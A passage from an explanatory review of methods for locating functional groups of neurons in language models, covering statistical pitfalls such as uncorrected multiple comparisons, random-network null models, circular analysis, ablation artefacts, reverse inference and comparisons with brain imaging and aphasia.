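In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) also looked for parts of a model that serve the same cognitive skills, but reached a very different conclusion, that skills were only weakly localised. They studied Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, and treated each weight matrix as one unit, which they call a module. Each layer has seven modules, four in the attention block and three in the MLP.

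Their method links skills to matrices through 174 sets of multiple-choice questions:

1. ChatGPT 3.5 lists the skills needed for up to 100 questions from each set.
2. A pruning algorithm removes the weights that seem least important for each set. A matrix counts as important for the set if many of its weights survive, with a reduction if pruning changes the model's accuracy.
3. For each skill and matrix, the researchers multiply how often each set needs the skill by how important the matrix is for that set, and add up the products.
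4. They link matrices that are important for the same skills, link skills that depend on the same matrices, and apply Louvain, the predecessor of Leiden, to both graphs.

The communities of skills bore almost no relation to standard categories such as memory, language and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index stayed between −0.05 and 0.08 however much Bhandari and colleagues pruned. The communities of matrices differed in their mix of skills, but when they fine-tuned only the matrices linked to a set of skills, the model did not clearly do better than when they fine-tuned the same number of random matrices. Fine-tuning all the matrices gave the highest accuracy.

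The difference in units could explain most of the disagreement. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for different domains lie largely in the same middle and late layers. An MLP matrix in these layers contains weights for thousands of neurons, including some for arithmetic and others for social reasoning. The matrix would therefore be important for both skills even if no neuron served both. An analysis of whole matrices could not separate the skills, so it could find weak localisation even if they were strongly localised among neurons.

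The tasks also differ. A minimal pair isolates one step because whatever the two versions share cancels out. Pruning for a set of exam questions preserves whatever the model needs to answer them, including the ability to read the question and choose a letter. These needs are similar for every set, so the important matrices will be too. A single question may require memory, reasoning and language at once, which makes it hard to link a matrix to any one of them. The skill labels also depend on ChatGPT 3.5's judgement.

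Fine-tuning is also a weaker test than ablation of where a skill is located. A random set of matrices may be able to learn a skill even if the model originally relied on other matrices for it. Equal accuracy after training therefore shows that the model can improve a skill in many places, but not that the skill was spread over all of them beforehand.

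## Testing whether a group is real

Most of the methods described so far return groups of neurons even if the network has no groups worth finding. A localiser that selects the top 1% of neurons will always select some, and ICA always extracts as many sources as the researcher asks for. Neuroscientists have faced the same problem with brain scans, and one of their best-known warnings about it is a scan of a dead salmon that appeared to show brain activity.

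### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to decide what emotion each person was feeling. They then used a standard analysis to compare each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, the signal differed between the two conditions in 16 of 8,064 voxels, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

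The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the voxel doesn't respond. A threshold of 0.001 therefore lets through about one unresponsive voxel in a thousand, or 8 out of 8,064. Finding 16 is not very surprising, because the researchers had smoothed the images. Smoothing makes neighbouring voxels share some of their noise, so false positives come in clumps.

Researchers can correct for the number of tests in two main ways. They can limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of even one false positive in the whole set. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. They can instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. In the salmon, chance should produce about 8 of the 16 results, so a researcher who knew nothing about the animal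 would estimate this share at one half. No voxels passed when Bennett and colleagues limited either rate to 5%, or even to 25%.

The experiment exposed a missing correction rather than a flaw in fMRI itself. In a longer account published under almost the same title, Bennett and colleagues write that they are not singling out functional imaging. They checked five journals and found that 347 of 490 fMRI studies already used a correction. Bennett told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that he was addressing the minority of researchers who didn't use one.

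### Testing every neuron in a language model

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 MLP layers with 14,336 hidden neurons each, or 458,752 in total. If a researcher compares two sets of texts that don't differ in any way that matters to the model, and accepts every neuron with p < 0.05, she will select about 22,900 neurons by chance. This is five times as many as the top 1% that a localiser usually keeps, so chance differences could fill the whole group. A threshold of 0.001 would still accept about 459 neurons, and the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.0000001. A correlation graph requires a test for each of the model's 105 billion or so pairs of neurons, and at p < 0.001, chance alone would link about 105 million of them.

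How much these false positives matter depends on how many neurons pass. If 30,000 neurons pass at a threshold of 0.05, about three quarters of them are probably false positives, compared with only about 9% if 5,000 pass at 0.001.

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the tests are correlated, as they are for neurons that respond to the same words. A permutation test avoids this excess strictness. The researcher randomly reassigns the texts to the two conditions, recomputes the t-value of every neuron and records the largest. After a thousand repetitions, she accepts only the neurons whose real t-values exceed 95% of these maxima. Reassigning the texts preserves the correlations between neurons, so the threshold takes them into account.

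Strict thresholds can also hide real effects. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a brain imaging experiment on attention. The usual map showed a single active cluster on the right side of the brain, but adding the weaker results in fainter colours revealed a similar response on the left. Someone who reports a group of neurons could likewise publish the statistics for all the other neurons, so that readers can see whether the group is clearly different from the rest or merely exceeds an arbitrary threshold.

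Correction deals only with chance differences, which are a smaller problem when text is plentiful. With a million texts in each condition, a difference of 0.01 standard deviations gives a t-value of about 7, which easily passes the Bonferroni threshold. The difference is real, but it might reflect sentence length or punctuation.

### Explanations of random networks

A network with random weights is the closest equivalent of a dead salmon, because it has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a random-weight version of BERT, an early transformer, and averaged each layer's vectors over the tokens. Some of the directions of greatest variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05 without correction. A simple classifier trained on the vectors also predicted this better than chance.

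A correction for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations, but the classifier's success may not be due to chance. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so every layer retains information about the words in a review. The classifier uses this information to learn which words are favourable, even though the network itself hasn't learned this.

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. Applied to groups of neurons, they are:

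- Estimation error: the group would change with another sample of text or another random seed, or the researcher did not correct for multiple tests.
- Misspecification: the form of explanation doesn't suit the network, for example because the concept is a direction and the search can return only lists of neurons.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible groups explain the results equally well.
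- A mismatch between measurement and claim: the researcher shows that the neurons contain information about a concept, but claims that the network uses them to compute it.

As a remedy for false discoveries, the paper proposes that researchers repeat the whole analysis on null models, which lack the mechanism they claim to have found. If T is the score for the real network and B is the number of null networks, then

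p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

With 100 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. A researcher who tests each of BERT's 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction therefore needs at least 239 null networks. Testing each neuron of Llama 3.1 8B this way would take more than nine million, so it makes more sense to compute one score for a whole group or a whole search.

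The researchers used 100 random networks to re-examine three kinds of classifier. Every layer of trained BERT predicted the sentiment of a review much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third classifier predicted the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M, whose random versions kept the trained word vectors that enter the first block. These vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random blocks lowered it to 0.38, while the trained blocks raised it slightly. The model had therefore learned something about geography, but much of it was already in the word vectors.

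### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Learned features can look meaningful in a random network too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model described the feature from example texts, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts were the ones that activated the feature.

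The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. Heap and colleagues also tested a trained model in which they replaced each token's input vector with new random numbers every time the token appeared, and its features scored close to chance. This suggests that a feature can score well merely because a token has the same vector each time it appears, as it does in a random network too.

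Heap and colleagues did find that features in trained and random models differ in what they respond to. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, where most features responded to one or a few tokens. The same measure would be useful for groups of neurons. If a supposed cooking group is active only on the word "recipe", a random network could easily contain a similar group.

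Heap and colleagues point out that these results don't mean autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They cite earlier work in which autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used the opposite control, a partly random autoencoder on a trained model. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their features, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing facts. However, one version could still learn a good deal, because its directions only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. That allows a component of up to 0.6 along any perpendicular direction learned in training.

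Their experiment with artificial data is clearer because they knew the true features in advance. They built vectors of 100 numbers from a dictionary of 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some active much more often than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation in the vectors. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A decomposition can therefore reproduce activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them.

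### Selecting and measuring with the same data

Even after correcting for multiple tests, a researcher can exaggerate what a group does by measuring it on the same data she used to select it. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed that some brain imaging studies reported correlations of 0.88 or even 0.96 between brain activity and personality. They argued that values this high were implausible because neither measurement is very repeatable. If personality scores have a reliability of 0.8 and fMRI signals 0.7, even a perfect relationship should produce a correlation of only about √(0.8 × 0.7), or 0.75.

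Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had obtained their results, and 53 answered. In 28 of these cases, the researchers had computed a correlation for every voxel, kept the voxels with high correlations, and then reported the correlation within that selection. Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure on pure noise, with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels per experiment. The selected voxels correlated strongly with a personality score that was itself random. They also compared the prices of 3,315 stocks with the temperature on an Alaskan island over ten days. The stocks they selected as the best matches had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature.

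Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this double dipping. It can also distort comparisons that the researcher did not use for selection. In a simulation published by the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, a region responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. Choosing voxels that responded more to A than to D favoured those in which noise had raised the response to A. The selected voxels appeared to respond significantly more to A than to B. Using separate data for selection removed this false difference.

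The remedy is to select the group on one half of the data and measure it on the other. For text, the researcher should divide whole documents between the halves, so that no passage contributes to both. If she uses the second half to choose a threshold or the number of groups, she needs a third set for the final measurement. Shilov and colleagues followed this principle by testing their communities on new prompts.

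Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated, but blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds more than double dipping. With ten subjects, only very high correlations can pass the threshold. Small samples cause the same problem for localisers. Even if no unit in a model preferred either condition, the top 1% of units would appear to separate the conditions by at least 1.1 standard deviations with ten texts per condition, as in AlKhamissi and colleagues' theory of mind localiser. With 240 texts per condition, as in their language localiser, the figure would be about 0.2. The problem is easier to reduce in artificial networks, because running more text costs much less than scanning more people.

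### Comparisons for a group of neurons

A researcher who has found a group can use five comparisons to eliminate simpler explanations for it:

| Comparison | What the researcher does | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Repeats the search on untrained versions of the network | The text and the architecture produce such groups without learning |
| Shuffled activity | Breaks the link between neurons but keeps each one's own activations | The neurons coincide by chance or because each is often active |
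| Matched random groups | Ablates other neurons of equal number and similar activation strength | Any comparable set would do as much damage |
| New data | Repeats the search on other documents | The group depends on one sample of text |
| New training run | Repeats the search on a model trained from another random start | The group is an accident of one run |

The result of the first comparison depends on how the researcher randomizes the weights. Heap and colleagues found that randomized models that kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix resembled the trained model more closely than the model with its actual starting weights did, so they make a stricter test. But even these may lack the few units with extreme activations that training often produces, so a group made of such units could pass the test without representing any concept.

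*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the activations as a null model. This requires only the activations the researcher has already recorded. If the rotated coordinates form equally good groups, the search has found nothing special about neurons as units, although it may have found real structure in the layer.

For the second comparison, the simplest method is to shuffle each neuron's activations separately across all tokens. This makes the test too lenient, because it also destroys the similarity between neighbouring tokens. Shifting each neuron's sequence of activations by a different number of tokens preserves this similarity. But two neurons that both respond to "the" will pass the test with either method. A stricter method shuffles each neuron's activations only among occurrences of the same token. The two neurons then remain correlated in the shuffled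 data, so only co-activation that depends on context can exceed the shuffled baseline.

In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) argues more generally for such demanding comparisons. He estimates that more than 3,000 studies of brain networks over a decade may have presented consequences of known facts as new discoveries. He recommends building the known facts into the comparison model. For a graph of neurons, those facts would include how often each neuron is active and that correlation is partly transitive.

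To build a matched random group, the researcher can replace each neuron in the real group with one from the same layer that has a similar average and spread of activation. She should also match the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the layer's output, since a weakly active neuron with a long vector can have a large effect. Liu and colleagues used random masks with many more units than their networks, but did not match them for activation strength. An extreme outlier may have no match, in which case it is better to ablate it separately and see whether the rest of the group still matters. If ablating 4 of 999 matched groups does at least as much damage as ablating the real one, the p-value is (1 + 4)/1,000, or 0.005.

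Stability across samples of text is easy to measure by running the search on each half of the data and comparing the overlap with what chance would produce, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did. But a stable group may still do nothing useful, because a unit that is extremely active on every text will appear in every sample. Varying the kind of text is also useful, since a group that recurs in a thousand news articles may not exist in computer code.

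Stability across training runs is harder to test because neuron 12 in one model doesn't correspond to neuron 12 in a separately trained one. The researcher can run the same texts through both models and match groups by their average activity on each token. She also needs to match random groups this way as a baseline, since the best of many comparisons will look good by chance. A group with no match in the second model may still be real, but specific to the first, because one model may solve a problem with a compact group of neurons while another spreads the computation across many.

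### What ablation can get wrong

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the original activation. Two invented neurons illustrate this:

| Neuron | Original value | Zero | Average | Value from another text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always between 4.9 and 5.1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | about 5 |
| 10 on half of all texts and 0 on the rest | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 or 10 |

Setting the first neuron to zero may do great damage, because later layers always received its constant contribution during training. Yet the other two replacements show that the neuron carries almost no information about the input. For the second neuron, zero is a normal value, whereas the average never occurs. Resampling, which takes the value from another text, always gives a value that the neuron can have, but half the time it changes nothing.

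Resampling can still create unnatural combinations of values. If two neurons are never active together, taking their values from different texts may make both active at once. Taking the whole group's values from the same text avoids this within the group, although those values may still not fit the activity in the rest of the network. Using a text with a different correct answer can also exaggerate the group's importance, as it did in Han and colleagues' main experiment.

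Unnatural activations can break a model for reasons unrelated to the group's function. Transformers usually rescale the vector at each token position to a standard size before the next module reads it. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, all of size 1 except for one outlier of size 1,000. The outlier accounts for nearly all of the vector's length, so rescaling makes the other coordinates very small. If an ablation removes the outlier, the other coordinates end up about 16 times as large after rescaling as they would have been with it. Every later module that reads this position then receives input far outside its normal range, and the model may fail at any task.

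To check whether ablating a group has damaged the model generally, researchers can test whether the model becomes much worse at predicting unrelated, ordinary text. Another warning sign is an effect that appears when the neurons' activations are replaced with zeros but not with averages or resampled values. Keeping the group and ablating everything else, as Shilov and colleagues did, is less open to the objection that general damage explains the result.

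Ablation can also miss neurons that matter, because another part of the network may do the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which two nodes both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Removing one node changes nothing because the other still carries the input, so the system breaks only when both are removed. The same redundancy explains why single ablations had little effect on the group that handles "an".

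Tests of sufficiency can't identify the right group here, because keeping only A, only B or both always gives the correct output. Preferring the smallest group doesn't help either, because A and B are equally small. Turning on each node separately does identify the right group. When X is 0, forcing A to 1 changes the output to 1, so A has an effect. Forcing B to 1 does the same, so only the group that contains both accounts for all the results.

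This example was easy because the two pathways were known in advance. In a large model, a backup may matter only on some inputs or become active only after the ablation. Comparing later layers before and after the ablation can reveal the second kind of backup. If other neurons start to promote the same answer once the group is ablated, the small change in the output understates what the group normally does.

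### Double dissociation

Suppose that ablating group 1 lowers a model's grammar score by 30 points and its arithmetic score by 2. The group may be specific to grammar, but it is also possible that grammar is simply easier to disrupt. Finding a second group with the opposite effect would rule this out:

| | Grammar | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90% | 80% |
| Without group 1 | 60% | 78% |
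| Without group 2 | 88% | 45% |

If both ablations caused only general damage, the model would do worse on both tasks after the more severe one. In the table, the model does worse on grammar without group 1 than without group 2, and the reverse is true for arithmetic. A difference in overall severity can't produce this pattern, so neuropsychologists rely on double dissociation to separate specific from general damage.

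On both tasks, the model must score well above chance but not close to 100%. A model that already guesses on arithmetic questions will seem unaffected by any ablation, and a model that scores nearly 100% may lose some of its ability before its score falls. The researcher should also use different problems to choose the groups and to test them. Otherwise, she may find neurons that matter only for those problems.

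Of the language model studies described earlier, the one by Han and colleagues came closest to a double dissociation, between language and formal reasoning. Jamaa and colleagues did not find one with their localisers for social reasoning and mathematics.

Even a clear double dissociation doesn't prove that a network has two separate modules. A row of neurons could produce the same result if each neuron contributed a little less to grammar and a little more to arithmetic than the one before. Removing the left end would mainly harm grammar and removing the right end would mainly harm arithmetic, but there would be no boundary in the row. To find out whether a boundary exists, the researcher would also have to ablate the neurons in the middle.

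## What a resemblance to the brain shows

Suppose a researcher has found a group of neurons, ruled out chance and general damage, and noticed that the group looks like one of the brain's functional networks. She might draw any of three conclusions:

- A method from neuroscience works on neural networks.
- Neural networks have the same organisation as the brain, with the same abilities in separate parts.
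- Neural networks and brains compute in the same way.

Each conclusion is stronger than the one before it and needs its own evidence. ICA can also separate the voices in a recording of a crowded room, so its success on a language model doesn't show that the model is like a brain. Two systems can also divide their work in the same way but do it differently. A mechanical calculator and an electronic one both have a part that stores numbers and a part that adds them, but the mechanical one adds by turning gears and the electronic one by switching transistors.

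### The convergence argument

The main argument for shared organisation comes from Han and colleagues, who found largely separate neurons for language and three kinds of reasoning. When distantly related species evolve the same trait separately, as bats and some whales did with echolocation, biologists treat this as evidence that the trait solves a common problem. Han and colleagues apply this reasoning to modularity, the division of a system into specialised parts. Evolution shaped the brain and next-word prediction shaped the models, so if both became modular, modularity may be a general principle of intelligent systems.

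The comparison is also relevant to why the brain is modular. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and giving each kind of task its own neurons can save energy by keeping most neurons quiet. But a standard transformer performs the same calculations however many of its neurons are active, and its training objective doesn't penalise active neurons. If transformers are modular too, saving energy can't be the only cause of modularity.

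Han and colleagues suggest that modularity keeps a model's calculations from interfering with each other. To predict the end of a detective novel, a model may have to work out a suspect's motive, the path of a bullet and the grammar of the sentence at the same time. Separate neurons keep these calculations apart. They also protect what the model has already learned, since a change that improves its arithmetic is less likely to damage its social reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but Han and colleagues leave the relationship between modularity and performance to future work.

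One objection is that brains and language models aren't independent cases. Bats and whales evolved echolocation separately, but language models learn from text written by people, whose brains are modular. Textbooks contain a lot of mathematics and novels a lot of social reasoning, so the text itself may already separate the abilities that the models later separate. A better test would be to train a model on several tasks generated by a computer program, without any human text.

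Some evidence from vision is less open to this objection. Han and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Katharina Dobs and others, in which a network trained to recognise both faces and objects developed a separate subnetwork for each. The network learned from photographs that people had labelled, but not from anything like a written record of human thought. Modularity can therefore arise from the demands of the tasks, but this doesn't show that a language model would develop the brain's particular divisions without human text.

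The tasks may also be poorly matched to the brain networks. Han and colleagues assigned each task to a domain based on what neuroscientists know about the corresponding network, but they acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested in a scanner. Their physical reasoning tasks include written questions about solubility and temperature, whereas Jason Fischer and colleagues identified the brain's physics network in 2016 largely with videos of unstable towers of blocks. The questions and the videos may not require the same ability.

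Choosing tasks from four distinct domains also makes it easier to find four clusters. A researcher who collected only red, yellow, green and blue paint samples would find four clusters of colour, even though colours vary continuously. Testing the models on tasks that fall between the domains, such as judging whether a frightened person could lift a heavy box, would show whether the models have real boundaries between them.

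A resemblance to the brain is most informative where the brain's division is surprising. Computer code has words and grammar, but the brain processes it mainly in the multiple demand network, which also handles arithmetic, rather than in the language network. In the models, code and arithmetic likewise shared more neurons than arithmetic and physical reasoning did. However, Han and colleagues' code tasks included functions that do arithmetic, and their category of code and algorithms also included sorting numbers and continuing number sequences. Numbers alone might explain some of the overlap. Code that only rearranges letters would be a fairer test.

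Han and colleagues also propose using language models to predict which brain network a new task will engage. This would answer much of the objection about categories, because the researchers would have to commit to a prediction before anyone scanned a person doing the task.

### Matching groups of units to brain networks

An earlier study compared units and brain networks directly. In 2024, Sun, Zhao and colleagues, in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, used fMRI recordings of 59 people listening to a spoken story. They gave the text of the story to BERT and three generations of Llama, and recorded the output coordinates of the MLP layers. Their procedure had four steps:

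1. Average each unit's activations over the tokens spoken during each scan, then blur the result with a standard curve for the blood response.
2. Find 64 time courses that approximately rebuild the activity of all the units, using as few as possible for each unit.
3. Assign each unit to the time course with the largest weight for that unit, which produces up to 64 groups.
4. Use the same 64 time courses to predict the activity of every voxel, and compare the resulting brain maps with 17 known functional networks.

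One time course from Llama 3 was associated with higher activity in the language network and two parts of the salience network, which responds to important events, and with lower activity in part of the visual cortex. In all four models, some brain networks appeared in many of the maps, including the language network and the default mode network, which is often active when people rest or follow a story. Others, such as the network for movement and touch, appeared less often.

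These matches show that activity in some units and some brain regions rises and falls together during a story. Many features of a story could cause this, including the rate of speech and the appearance of a new character. The maps also usually cover several brain networks at once, so a group of units doesn't correspond to a single network. Repeating the procedure with random-weight models would show how many of the matches depend on what the models learned.

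Even if a match depends on learning, the model may not use the matching units for the task people were doing. Testing this requires choosing units by their resemblance to the brain and then removing them.

### Brain-like attention heads and the pattern task

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, did this with attention heads. The task was to complete a sequence such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the answer is "risk". This sequence follows AAABAAAB, one of eight abstract patterns in the task. People had already done the task with icons while researchers recorded their eye movements and EEG (electroencephalography), which measures voltages on the scalp.

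An attention head's output and an EEG signal have no units in common, so the researchers compared how each one differs from pattern to pattern. For the EEG, they averaged the signal from 17 electrodes at the front of the scalp during the 0.6 seconds after the start of each fixation, when the eyes settled on a symbol. This gave one waveform for each of the eight patterns. They computed the difference between every two waveforms as 1 minus their correlation, which produced a list of 28 differences, one for each pair of patterns. They made a similar list for each attention head, and the head's brain score was the rank correlation between the two lists. A head scores highly if its outputs are similar for patterns that produce similar brain signals.

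They also estimated each head's effect on the answer by scrambling the pattern in the prompt, restoring the head's normal output and measuring how much the restoration raised the probability of the correct answer. Across 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the brain scores were almost uncorrelated with these effects, with an average rank correlation of 0.017.

Next, they removed heads in order of different scores and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing equally many random heads. The table gives the largest average difference:

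| Heads removed first | Extra loss, in percentage points | Share of heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest estimated effect on the answer | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Best at representing the pattern in any format | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Most similar to the EEG | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Most focused on repeated symbols | 11.2 | 15.5% |

Over the first 30% of heads removed, taking out the brain-like heads did more damage than taking out random ones in 15 of the 17 models, so the brain-like heads had some importance. But resemblance to the brain was a poor guide to which heads mattered most. The comparison with the top row is somewhat unfair, because Pinier and colleagues chose those heads for their effect on the answer, but it shows how much damage removing a well-chosen set can do.

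The clearest separation between resemblance and function came from what the researchers call novelty heads, which attend to the symbol that appears only once, such as "risk" in the example. The researchers first noticed them among the brain-like heads of Llama 3.1 70B. In every model, the heads that best fitted this description attended to roughly the same symbols that people looked at, with an average correlation of 0.37. In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that appears once is also the answer, which may be why both people and models attend to it. Yet removing novelty heads usually did less harm than removing random ones, so a head can attend to the right symbol without the model using its output.

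Pinier and colleagues show that resemblance to the brain is a weak substitute for measuring a unit's effect, but their results concern one task and one summary of the brain's activity. The EEG signal may partly reflect looking, attention and difficulty as well as reasoning, and a list of 28 differences is little to compare a head against. Other heads may also compensate when researchers remove a brain-like one. The results don't contradict the evidence that AlKhamissi and colleagues' language-selective units were both important and somewhat brain-like, because those units were selected by their response to language, not by their resemblance to the brain.

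### Damaged models and stroke patients

Researchers can also compare how brains and models fail. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) gave the same picture-naming and sentence-completion tests to stroke patients with aphasia and to a damaged vision-language model with 13 billion parameters. They damaged the model by multiplying some of the weights in one layer by random numbers centred on 1. They varied the layer, the share of weights and the amount of noise.

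They then sorted the errors into types. Calling a sheep a "goat" is a semantic error, and calling it a "sheeb" is a phonemic error, which distorts the sound of the word. Each damaged model and each patient had an error profile, the proportion of responses of each type. The researchers used the patients' data to fit regressions that predict damage in 24 brain regions from the error profile. They then entered each damaged model's profile into these regressions to predict a brain lesion, as if the model were a patient.

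To check the prediction, the researchers found the five patients whose errors were most similar to the damaged model's and averaged their lesions. The predicted lesion resembled this average more than it resembled the lesions of random patients in 67% of 1,987 versions of the damaged model for picture naming, and in 68% of 2,228 for sentence completion. The correlation was higher by an average of only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences.

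This test is weaker evidence about the model than it seems, because a randomly generated error profile would tend to pass it too. The regressions would predict the damage typical of patients who make roughly those errors, and the five patients with the most similar errors would tend to have that damage. The match would show only that errors predict lesions in people. The final regressions also used data from all the patients, including the five in each comparison. Running the test on random profiles would show how much of the result depends on the model.

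The same problem affects another finding. Profiles with many semantic errors led to predicted damage in the brain's ventral stream, which links sounds to meanings, and those with many phonemic errors to predicted damage in the dorsal stream, which links sounds to speech movements. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that this division may come from the patients' data. The study shows that damaging a model can produce mixtures of errors within the human range, though the model made phonemic errors much less often than patients did.

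Fridriksson told Europa Press, in *Así estudian los científicos el lenguaje de la IA*, that previous comparisons of human and AI language were almost all correlational and that this approach establishes cause and effect. Damage does cause the errors within each system, but the link between the two systems is still a resemblance. He also said that the correspondence is between patterns of failure and not between structures. (He and another author have ownership interests in companies that hold patents on the method.)

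Two later studies from the group made closer comparisons. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that particular kinds of damage to a model could reproduce the complete error profiles of individual patients. But a model can make the same proportion of semantic errors as a patient while failing on different pictures. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) therefore checked whether the same pictures were difficult for both, using 175 pictures, 88 patients and about 37 million attempts by damaged versions of the model.

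They made their predictions from the model's design before examining the patients' data. The model chooses between words with related meanings, so its semantic errors should occur on the same pictures as the patients' errors. It has no stage that assembles speech sounds, so errors that arise at that stage in people should not match. For six of eight response types, including semantic errors and correct answers, the correlation between the model and the patients across pictures was between 0.32 and 0.50. The correlations were 0.11 for real words that only sound like the target, such as "mat" for "cat", and 0.08 for invented words unrelated to it, and neither was significant. The predictions were clear for only six of the eight types, and all six were right.

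This is much stronger evidence than the predicted lesions. Some of the same pictures are hard for both people and the model to name, but the model lacks a stage that people have. The shared difficulty may simply arise because both patients and models have encountered the names of unfamiliar objects less often. Comparing only pictures with equally common names would help to separate the effect of familiarity from a shared way of choosing words.

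An independent study is less encouraging. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set parameters to zero in five models with about 1 billion parameters and assessed 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia. Every symptom they looked for appeared, but mostly in different proportions from those in people with aphasia. They conclude that aphasia syndromes depend strongly on the details of learning and processing, so damage to a language system doesn't automatically produce them. Their models were smaller than the South Carolina group's, the damage was more abrupt and the tests were different, and it is unclear which of these differences explains the disagreement.

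### Reverse inference and the naming of groups

Naming a group after a brain network can introduce a further error. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the psychologist Russell Poldrack criticised what he called reverse inference. A researcher sees activity in a region that is known to respond to language and concludes that the person must be using language. But the region may respond to other things as well. Bayes' rule shows how strong the conclusion can be:

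P(process given activity) = P(activity given process) × P(process) / P(activity)

Poldrack tested this on Broca's area, a part of the frontal lobe traditionally linked to language, using a database of published imaging results. The area was active in 19% of the comparisons that involved language (166 of 869) and 8% of those that did not (199 of 2,353). If the probability that a task involved language was 50% before the scan, activity in the area raises it to 69%. If it was 27%, the share of comparisons in the database that involved language, activity raises it only to 45%.

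The same calculation applies to neurons. Suppose a group is active on 80% of texts that contain a lie and on 10% of other texts. In a test set where half the texts contain a lie, 89% of the texts that activate the group will contain one, so "deception group" seems a good name. But if only 1% of ordinary texts contain a lie, the figure falls to 7%. Most of the texts that activate the group might be fiction, jokes or discussions of honesty. Someone who used the group to monitor a model would receive about 12 false alarms for every lie detected.

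A name taken from neuroscience, such as "theory of mind network", may lead readers to assume that a group of units in a model does what the brain's network does. Yet one of the groups that Tsvilodub and colleagues found with social localisers mattered about as much for keeping track of objects as for social tasks. It is safer to name a group after what activates it and what changes when it is removed, and to measure how often it is active on texts unrelated to the name.

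A label may also not apply to a new task. Pinier and colleagues used eight tasks, including prose, retrieving information and working out whom a pronoun refers to, to test whether novelty heads, which did little for pattern completion, served some other purpose. On seven tasks, removing novelty heads did less damage than removing random heads typically did. On the eighth, the damage was within the range for random heads. They say that the name describes only what the heads attend to. Calling them "novelty detectors" would imply a function that did not show up in any of these tests.

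### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Even methods that work as intended can leave a researcher far from understanding a system. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied standard analyses from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early Apple and Atari computers. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check their results against that knowledge. They simulated its 3,510 transistors and treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours.

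They first removed each transistor in turn. Almost half of the removals stopped all three games from starting, and about as many had no effect. Some stopped only one game. The chip's transistors carry out general operations, such as adding and moving numbers, and the differences between the games lie in the programs stored in memory. A transistor can be necessary for just one game because only that game needs a certain operation, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude from these results that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors".

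Other analyses were similarly misleading or incomplete. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Non-negative matrix factorisation, a relative of the method that Shafran and colleagues used on neurons, found patterns that followed the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. These signals are real parts of the chip's operation, but none of the analyses revealed how the chip works: registers hold numbers, circuits add them, and instructions control both.

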